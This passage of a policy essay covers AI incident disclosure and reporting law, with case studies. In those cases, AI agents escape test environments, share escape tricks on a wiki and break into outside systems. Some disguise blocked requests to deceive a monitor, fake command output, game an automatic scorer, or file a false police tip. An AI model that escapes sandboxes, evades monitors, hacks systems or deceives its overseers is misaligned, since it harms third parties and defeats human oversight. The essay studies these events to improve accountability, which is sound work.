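The two software cases show why coordinated disclosure is appealing. Publishing a flaw is better than waiting indefinitely for a fix, but reporting it privately with a deadline can be better than either. For a jailbreak with no fix, publishing the method is worse than withholding it unless attackers are certain to find it anyway. A developer can still publish how often its safeguards fail, as some do in system cards, because an attacker learns very little from a failure rate about how to cause a failure.

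The cryptography case depends mostly on how soon others will make the same discovery. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could too, and Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that other countries also have research labs. But the calculation leaves out the number of attackers. A weakness known to one foreign intelligence service is less dangerous to most people than one that every criminal can read about, so the calculation makes publication look better than it is.

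The companies could also publish the names of the algorithms without their methods. They were right to withhold the methods, which would help attackers a great deal and add little for a bank that has to replace the algorithm either way. Their case for withholding the names is weaker. A name would show capable attackers where to look, but it would also help the bank decide which systems to replace first. The case weakens further as critical systems migrate and experts narrow down the possibilities.

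### When praise for safe models points to unsafe ones

A disclosure about one model can reveal something about another. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem for AI-generated child sexual abuse material in *Position*. If careful developers describe their child-safety measures, responsible users can choose well-protected models, but offenders can look for models whose developers describe none.

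Kale and colleagues checked the public documentation of 14 popular image and video generators. Nine had a model or system card, but only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora models discussed child sexual abuse material. The researchers caution that a developer may have safeguards it doesn't mention. An offender therefore can't currently learn much from a developer's silence. If nearly all careful developers disclosed their measures, silence would become a more reliable sign of a poorly protected model.

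Shevlane and Dafoe's questions still favour some disclosure here. Many offenders would find unprotected models anyway, because they already work together to get around safeguards and most of this material comes from open-weight models. A list of unprotected models would mainly help newcomers.

Defenders especially need information from developers here. Outside researchers can normally test a safeguard by trying to get around it, but in the United States it is illegal to generate this material even for a test, so a developer's own statement may be the only evidence the public has. At least partial defences are also available. A company can add safeguards to a hosted model, and platforms that distribute an open-weight model can take it down, although nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

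Developers should therefore tell the public whether they removed such material from their training data and whether anyone has assessed their safeguards. They should share known gaps and the details of their detection methods only with child-protection organizations and the platforms that need them. Kale and colleagues likewise want governments to make developers disclose whether they filtered their training data. They also note that disclosure does little if a developer is allowed to release a model without safeguards. A minimum standard for release would leave offenders with fewer unprotected models.

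### Who should hear what

A single weakness often needs several disclosures with different amounts of detail. The defaults below suit most cases, but everyone should move faster if attackers are already using the weakness.

| Recipient | What to tell them | When | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | The kind of weakness, the products it affects, how serious it is and what users can do | When a fix is ready or a set date arrives, or sooner if people can protect themselves | Working methods and details of how detection works |
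| Vetted researchers | Enough to reproduce the weakness and test repairs, including the numbers of attempts and successes | Once the affected developers have had time to respond | Illegal material and users' personal data |
| Other developers | The method, the models it worked on and the countermeasures that helped, or just a short warning if their models seem unaffected | As soon as someone has confirmed the weakness | Users' identities, unless they are needed to stop an attack |
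| Governments | How serious the weakness is, which essential services it exposes, who else knows and when the public will hear | Immediately if it threatens lives or critical systems | The method, unless the agency needs it to protect people |

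## Laws that require developers to report serious incidents

Developers mostly decide what to tell others about misuse and weaknesses, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require them to report the most serious events to a government office by a deadline. The European law calls such an event a "serious incident", and the three American laws call it a "critical safety incident".

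California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's reporting duty began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### What counts in the American states

New York and Illinois copied California's definition almost word for word. The text of SB 53, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

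- **Stolen or altered weights:** someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without permission, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
- **Catastrophe:** a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out does not count.

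A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

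These conditions exclude many serious incidents. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the theft alone would not trigger a report. If criminals used a model to carry out a cyberattack that caused $2 billion of damage, the developer would probably have no duty to report that either, as long as the criminals closely supervised the model.

New York's legislature originally passed a wider definition of a reportable incident. According to Mondaq, developers would have had to report events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, including unauthorized access to the weights and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that aligned key definitions with California's (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Summaries of the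 older version are still online and can give the impression that New York requires much more than it does.

The table compares the reporting duties. It draws on the legal texts in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and, for the EU's code of practice, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

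| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | The same as California | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What counts | The four kinds above | The same | The same | Death or serious harm, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights law; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
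| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or having facts that support a reasonable belief | Having facts that support a reasonable belief | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
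| What the public sees | Anonymous yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymous yearly summary from 2028 | Anonymous yearly summary from 2029 | No public report required |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of yearly sales |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In that case the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

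The date from which a reporting deadline is counted can matter more than the number of days allowed. Suppose a model causes a reportable incident on June 1. The developer has good reason to believe this by June 10 and confirms it on July 1. In Illinois, the report is due on June 13. New York probably has the same deadline, although a developer might try to count from the later date when it determined that an incident had occurred. In California, the developer could argue that it "discovered" the incident only when it confirmed it, which would move the deadline to July 16.

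The state fines are small and apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A smaller company that trains a large enough model must also report incidents, but faces no fine under these provisions if it doesn't. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the revenue line. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

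The public can't obtain individual reports through public-records requests in any of the three states. California's first yearly summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If developers decided that none of the events of 2026 qualified, the summary may contain very little.

### The European deadlines and their weak foundation

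Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. The Act counts an incident as serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. This definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, has no minimum of 50 victims, so a single death can be enough.

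The code of practice is a voluntary document that helps developers show they comply with the Act. It gives developers two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for the remaining harms. One reason to set a shorter deadline for a breach than for a death is that a breach is more likely to be still going on.

A developer's first report must describe the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the response so far. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send updates at least every four weeks. A final report analyzing the cause is due within 60 days of the resolution. Staged reporting is the best feature of any of the four regimes because it lets developers report promptly, before they have all the facts.

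The five-day deadline has a weak legal basis, however. Under the code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any conflicting reading of the code, and the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A developer could therefore argue that a hack which caused no serious harm is not a serious incident, so no deadline applies. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but *AI Goes Off Script* points out that the guidelines are not binding (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* also lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves unanswered.

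The code also defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. This concept is well suited to early warning, but developers have to supply data on near misses only as part of a report on an actual serious incident.

### What general American law adds

No general US federal law requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. The Reuters article *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes older laws that cover some of the consequences. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information, and some federal laws add duties in areas such as health care and finance. The Federal Trade Commission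 can also take action against a company that misleads consumers about its safeguards.

These laws protect investors and people whose data has leaked. They work poorly for AI incidents because a developer may learn something alarming about its model without any loss to either group. Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks by AI agents did not expose personal data.

One bill in Congress would require developers to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Another proposal would let the Commerce Secretary demand evidence that developers are taking reasonable precautions. Neither was law when Merken and Scarcella described them in mid-September 2026, and Fischer and Presta still found no clear federal duty to report at the end of November. The White House Accord that major developers signed in September commits them to internal controls and audits,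 but it is voluntary.

Each of the three states can accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule in place of its own. New York would still require a copy of every report, which seems wise because no one knows much about the federal body that would receive them.

### Five incidents and how long they stayed private

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI handled this as a conventional security incident and disclosed it publicly the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It also reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, published a technical report and allowed the evaluation group METR to investigate.

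OpenAI was much slower to disclose an earlier incident. From May 24, its agents used a dormant German wiki for software developers to share answers to their timed research tasks and ways of escaping their test environments. Outside researchers later counted about 18,000 posts, including some on other sites. Addresses on OpenAI's network first appeared in the wiki's records on June 21, and the editing stopped the next day. The public learned about the incident on September 4, when the researchers published their findings. OpenAI confirmed its role a day later, about 11 weeks after the first recorded visit from its network.

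The visit doesn't prove that OpenAI's leaders knew about the posts in June. But Reuters reported that they had known for weeks and kept the matter hidden while they dealt with Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

OpenAI also discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

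Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

Anthropic disclosed the mildest of the five cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the website marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

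These delays are hard to compare fairly, because some are counted from the event and others from its discovery, and some end with a private notice and others with a public one. They still suggest the developers had no settled practice. OpenAI, for example, disclosed one break-in within a day but took a month to tell the victim of another.

### Applying the definitions

The next table shows which of these events each definition would cover, regardless of where the event happened or whether the law was already in force. It also includes the Tumbler Ridge shooting as a case of human misuse.

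| Event | Delay | State definition | EU AI Act's definition | Deadline in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | One day, to the public | Arguable, as deception | Probably not met | Five days |
| Posts on the wiki | About 11 weeks from OpenAI's first known visit | Arguable, as deception | Not met | None that clearly fits |
| Breach of the Medicare portal | A month, to the government | Probably not met | Probably not met | Five days, if the breach was serious |
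| Gemini's intrusions | Nearly two months, to the public | Probably not met | Probably not met | Five days, if the breaches were serious |
| Claude's false police tip | About two months, to the police | Not met | Not met | None |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | About eight months from the ban to the report to police | Not met | Met if ChatGPT contributed to the deaths | Ten days from learning of the model's role |

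The false tip clearly triggers no duty under any of these rules, and the wiki posts trigger almost none. Nobody died in any of the first five cases, and there is no sign of damage approaching $1 billion, so under the state laws only the deception clause could apply. One trick that the agents shared on the wiki made blocked requests look like traffic to a legitimate Microsoft address, which is a fairly plain example of deceiving a monitor. But the agents used the wiki mainly to do better on their tasks, and OpenAI could argue that the deception did not demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is also unclear whether the break-in at Hugging Face demonstrated such a risk. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition.

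The developer is the first to judge whether an event qualifies, and it does so in private. If it decides that the event doesn't qualify, the state may never learn about it. All three states must also give members of the public a way to file reports, but outsiders rarely see what happens inside a test environment. The wiki was an exception because the agents' posts were public.

The state definition covers little human misuse. The Tumbler Ridge attack had fewer victims than the laws require, and it wouldn't have qualified even with more, because a shooting by a person isn't one of the listed types of catastrophe. The EU's definition could apply, since it covers deaths to which a model contributed indirectly. Latham & Watkins report that the Commission considers an indirect causal link sufficient under a similar duty for other AI systems. But even under the EU's definition, OpenAI would have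 had nothing to report in June 2025, when its reviewers banned the account and a warning might still have helped.

Defining a serious incident by death, injury or major damage suits a regulator that mainly investigates disasters, but it is a poor way to prevent them. Suppose, for illustration, that agents escape from test environments 100 times a year and that each escape has a 1 in 200 chance of causing reportable harm. The chance that the regulator receives no reports all year is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. It could then easily conclude that the danger had fallen when it had not changed.

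The wiki case is the best real example of a missed warning. OpenAI's agents were sharing escape methods on the wiki by June, and in July its agents got out of a test and into Hugging Face. A regulator that had heard about the posts in June would have had good reason to ask how well OpenAI had sealed its test environments, even if the agents in July used none of the methods from the wiki.

### OpenAI's promises and the Commission's inquiries

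The large American developers had little guidance when these incidents began. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, looked for incident-reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and found none.

OpenAI says it treated the wiki posts as research on misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developer or users intend. It usually reports such research in system cards. It treated the break-in at Hugging Face as a security incident because it affected the security of both companies. The distinction is understandable, but it meant that what the public heard, and when, depended on how the company classified each event.

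In September, OpenAI promised that within weeks it would publish a framework for reporting misalignment, and said it was working with dozens of government agencies on this. On September 16, it disclosed six more cases of unexpected, concerning or unauthorized model behaviour and said it would publish such reports regularly, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. This is an improvement, because most of these cases probably would not have met the legal definitions.

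A company that sets its own reporting deadlines also decides which event they are counted from, and it can change these rules later. California could make such deadlines firmer under an existing law, SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they respond to critical safety incidents, and it allows fines for those that break their own framework. If OpenAI put its reporting deadlines in its framework, the state's attorney general could probably enforce them. OpenAI should do this if it wants people to rely on the deadlines.

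The EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's report about Hugging Face insufficient. By mid-October, the office was also looking into Anthropic, whose models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), The Next Web reported that lawyers disputed whether the AI Act covered these cases. Some argue that its research exemption applies to models being tested.

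Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory text, supports the Commission on this point. It calls for a report if the "development or use" of a general-purpose model causes a serious incident, which suggests that legislators meant to cover more than finished products. But a recital only helps to interpret a law, and the incident would still have to be serious.

On December 6, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the Commission establishes that a hack without serious damage is reportable, the code's five-day deadline will have a firm basis; otherwise, any developer will be able to treat it as optional.

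### How broad the duty should be

Defining incidents more broadly would catch more of the missed warnings, but a very broad definition would produce too many reports. Suppose a developer's agents perform 10 million tasks a day and do something nobody requested in one task out of 100,000. If the developer had to report every such act, it would file 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year. Most would be trivial, such as an agent opening a file it didn't need, and a small state office could easily overlook the serious ones.

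A broad reporting duty is also risky when it covers users. The Future of Life Institute notes that Chinese rules from 2023 require AI services to report user misuse to the authorities. Such rules would cover far more human misuse than the American laws do, but they carry the same dangers as a duty to refer every suspicious user to the police. A duty to report what a model did on its own raises fewer privacy problems.

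A sensible rule would define a short list of warning events by what happened instead of by how much damage followed. Developers would report individually, within 72 hours, if:

- a model enters an outside computer system without permission;
- a model gets around its developer's monitoring or escapes a test environment;
- someone gains unauthorized access to the weights of a highly capable model.

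Developers would count lesser events and submit the totals periodically. The state laws already require large developers to send summaries, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, and those summaries could include the totals. Under this rule, OpenAI and Google would have had to report the intrusions at Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and Gemini's three targets. OpenAI would also have had to report the wiki posts if any agent had used the escape methods it found there. Claude's false tip would have appeared only in the totals.

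Developers should also notify the affected organization directly. None of the four reporting duties requires a developer to notify the owner of a system that its model has entered. In the Medicare case, the portal's operators needed the information most, because they could fix the vulnerability and look for other damage. Notifying them within 72 hours would have been more useful than a polished report a month later.

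Developers object that early accounts are often wrong, which is presumably why OpenAI waited to finish its investigation before telling Australia. The objection is a good reason not to demand a full public explanation within three days, but a weak one against requiring a short private notice. The EU's code lets developers record what they don't yet know, and the state laws let them file amended reports. California also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith from its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Delay can also make reports less accurate, since early evidence of an incident is often "ephemeral, and easily lost", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

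The risk of legal action is a more serious obstacle, because a report gives the government, and perhaps later a court, a description of what went wrong. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). In Illinois, the attorney general will both receive the reports and sue for fines. A company that expects a report to cost it $100 million in lawsuits has little financial reason to file one if the penalty for not filing is at most $1 million.

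The Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. Legislators could go further and bar courts from treating the report itself as proof of fault. Developers should remain fully liable for the incident, because immunity would let them escape responsibility for serious harm by reporting it on time. Legislators should also raise the penalty for deliberate concealment well above $1 million, preferably to a share of revenue, so that hiding an incident costs more than reporting it.

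## Outside checks, and whether disclosure changes conduct

Developers write most of the disclosures described so far. They also choose the tests for their system cards, the cases for their threat reports, and when to conclude that an incident has occurred. They can mislead readers just by leaving something out, and those who see only the finished document can't tell.

Outside evaluators, auditors and employees can all check a developer's account of misuse. An outside evaluator needs access to the company's records and enough freedom to choose the questions and publish the answers. An auditor needs a standard that someone else wrote and some protection from being replaced by the client after an unwelcome finding. An employee needs somewhere to report a problem and a good chance of keeping the job afterwards. Employees often know about problems first because they are present when things go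 wrong.

### What METR could see at OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the model's unedited written reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff.

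Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, summarized the findings in a post of the same title. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on a hacking test, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within four hours, they had found a cheat that worked on every task. They kept going because they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would fail any agent that had obviously cheated, and their most common reason for the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the output of a command. But they rarely seemed to want to deceive people, and that finding is easier to believe from outsiders than it would have been from OpenAI.

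The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, mostly between July 7 and 13. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. Agents had been using such message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but the investigators didn't cover either.

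The investigators also couldn't run the internal model behind most of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers had no access either. Because they had so little time, the investigators relied heavily on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts, even though it had accounted for roughly 5% of the activity in the attack. In one case, an AI system's summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR saw no sign that this was intentional, but the method would fail badly if a developer's models tended to play down one another's misconduct.

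The result provides good evidence about what the agents did but very little about whether OpenAI was at fault. According to The Decoder, METR had urged companies in July to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones. METR wanted those investigations to cover how a model's motives had arisen from its training, a question that OpenAI's terms left out.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, and METR's *Updates* page reports funding commitments of about $71 million over six months, so it doesn't depend on developers for money. But it needs their permission to investigate again, and a critic can fairly say this gives it a reason to accept narrow terms. Nothing in the published account suggests that METR softened its findings.

 

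Evaluators can also find weaknesses by trying to get past a company's defences. METR staff spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March, and a METR employee and a Redwood employee did the same at OpenAI later in the year. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. This kind of access also makes evaluators targets. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys earlier in 2026, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

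Government evaluators face limits too. The UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). If a developer changes its safeguards after the last outside test, the public has only the developer's word that the released safeguards work.

### What Anthropic let METR publish

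METR had much more time at Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, a small team spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The study was not about misuse, but a developer whose models improve faster has less time to fix its safeguards between releases.

The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. This estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

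METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team found most informative. Readers therefore can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that could "accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help rivals do it, but a company could give the same reason for hiding almost anything about its research.

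Two terms of the agreement made the redactions less harmful. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. METR used this right to disclose redactions to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Every outside review should have at least these terms, since readers who know that evidence is missing can discount the conclusion accordingly.

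The private access also exposed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

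METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, and also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been harsher in May, when it found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic deserves credit for inviting reviewers who publish criticism like this.

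Outside reviews do not always require heavy redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and withheld little that affected the report's conclusions. When evidence is too sensitive to publish, a public body could still read it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the redactions as a condition of getting a report at all, but suggested that Congress obtain the full version.

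### An accord with auditors and no common standard

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking.
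- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The original text had no dates. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The deadline for hiring an auditor is also a month before the one for the minimum standards.

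The accord is voluntary and has no stated penalty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". A company that falsely told customers it had kept its commitments might still face action by the Federal Trade Commission, but missing a deadline would probably bring only some bad publicity.

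Supporters see the accord as companies taking responsibility without waiting for a law. David Sacks, a White House adviser, made roughly this argument, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that safety is how companies earn trust. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed but called it only "a start". The signatories also accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, so the accord could become a draft for legislation.

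Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a demanding evaluator while another paid a firm to examine controls that the firm had helped design, and both would have kept the promise. The criticism is right, even though Desai's company sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules.

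Defining independence would solve only part of the problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, noted that no agreed methods exist for evaluating even cyber, chemical or biological capability. Without them, an auditor can confirm that a developer followed its own procedure but will struggle to judge whether the procedure keeps anyone safe, so a company could pass by writing an easy procedure and following it.

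Who pays the auditor also matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants went on to pollute less. Under the accord, each AI company hires its own auditor. Companies could instead pay into a shared fund from which someone else appoints the auditors.

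### Employees who disagree with a decision

Basu notes that The New York Times reported, on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, some employees saw the problem long before METR arrived.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 12, 2026) forbids retaliation, provides an anonymous reporting line, and lets staff go to regulators, the police or Congress without telling the company first. It also covers contractors and interns, which is useful because companies often use outside workers for content review.

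The policy is weaker on safety than on ordinary misconduct. If an employee reports fraud, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, assigns an investigator, and normally gives an update within 30 days. If the concern is about safety, the compliance team asks experts whether the right decision-makers had enough information, and may refer the matter to senior leadership or a board committee. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation.

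The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits allege that safety staff urged management to contact the police and were overruled. If this is true, the compliance team could, under this policy, conclude that the appropriate people had made an informed decision and close the matter. That process is reasonable for a disagreement about product design, but it is a poor way to review a decision that might lead to deaths, because the "right decision makers" may be the people whose judgement is in question.

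California's SB 53 adds legal protection, but only for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the state's attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The act's threshold for catastrophic risk is so high that a reviewer worried about one dangerous user would probably have to rely on more general employment law.

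The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to pass a law protecting AI whistleblowers. A federal law should protect anyone who works on safeguards, including contractors, when they report any serious danger to life. It should also let employees show confidential records to a regulator. A safe official way to report concerns is more important because OpenAI's policy classifies unauthorized leaks to the media as misconduct.

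### Breach notices, restaurant grades and factory emissions

Outside checks can make a developer's disclosures more accurate, but accurate disclosure does not necessarily lead companies to behave better. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from other fields.

California began requiring organizations to notify people of stolen personal data in 2003, and most other states followed over the next few years. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used the different starting dates to compare changes in identity theft complaints between states that had adopted a law and states that hadn't yet, from 2002 to 2009. The laws appeared to reduce identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. Breaches caused at most about 35% of known identity theft, so the reduction in total identity theft would be around 2%.

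An earlier version of the study, using data up to 2006, found no statistically significant effect. Complaints are also an imperfect measure, because someone who receives a breach notice may look harder for fraud and report more of it. *More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020) covered 2005 to 2017 and again found a slight reduction. A small benefit seems likely, but it may come from customers protecting themselves after a notice as well as from companies improving security, and people named in a secret police dossier have fewer ways to protect themselves.

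Restaurant grades once looked like a much bigger success, and for years they were a standard example of disclosure that worked. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene grades in the window. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) compared the county with the rest of California and found that inspection scores rose, customers took more notice of hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

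Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reanalyzed the case in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, using more hospital data and new records of reported illnesses, and found no support for the 20% effect. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before grading began, so illness would have fallen anyway. The same method showed the same apparent effect in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Scores may have risen because kitchens got cleaner, but inspectors may also have become more generous.

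A drop in incidents after AI disclosure rules pass may not mean the rules worked. Governments tend to pass such rules after an alarming run of incidents, and an unusually bad year is often followed by a better one with or without a new law.

The Toxics Release Inventory is the closest match to incident reporting. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report how much of certain chemicals they release, and the government publishes the figures. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most when the figures came out went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

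But the factories supplied these numbers themselves. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, found that large reported drops did not always match readings from government air monitors. Factories also only have to report chemicals they use above a certain amount, so a factory that drops just below it disappears from the data while still polluting. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, found that this could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. AI developers could produce a similar apparent improvement by classifying more events as minor.

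### When readers can act on a report

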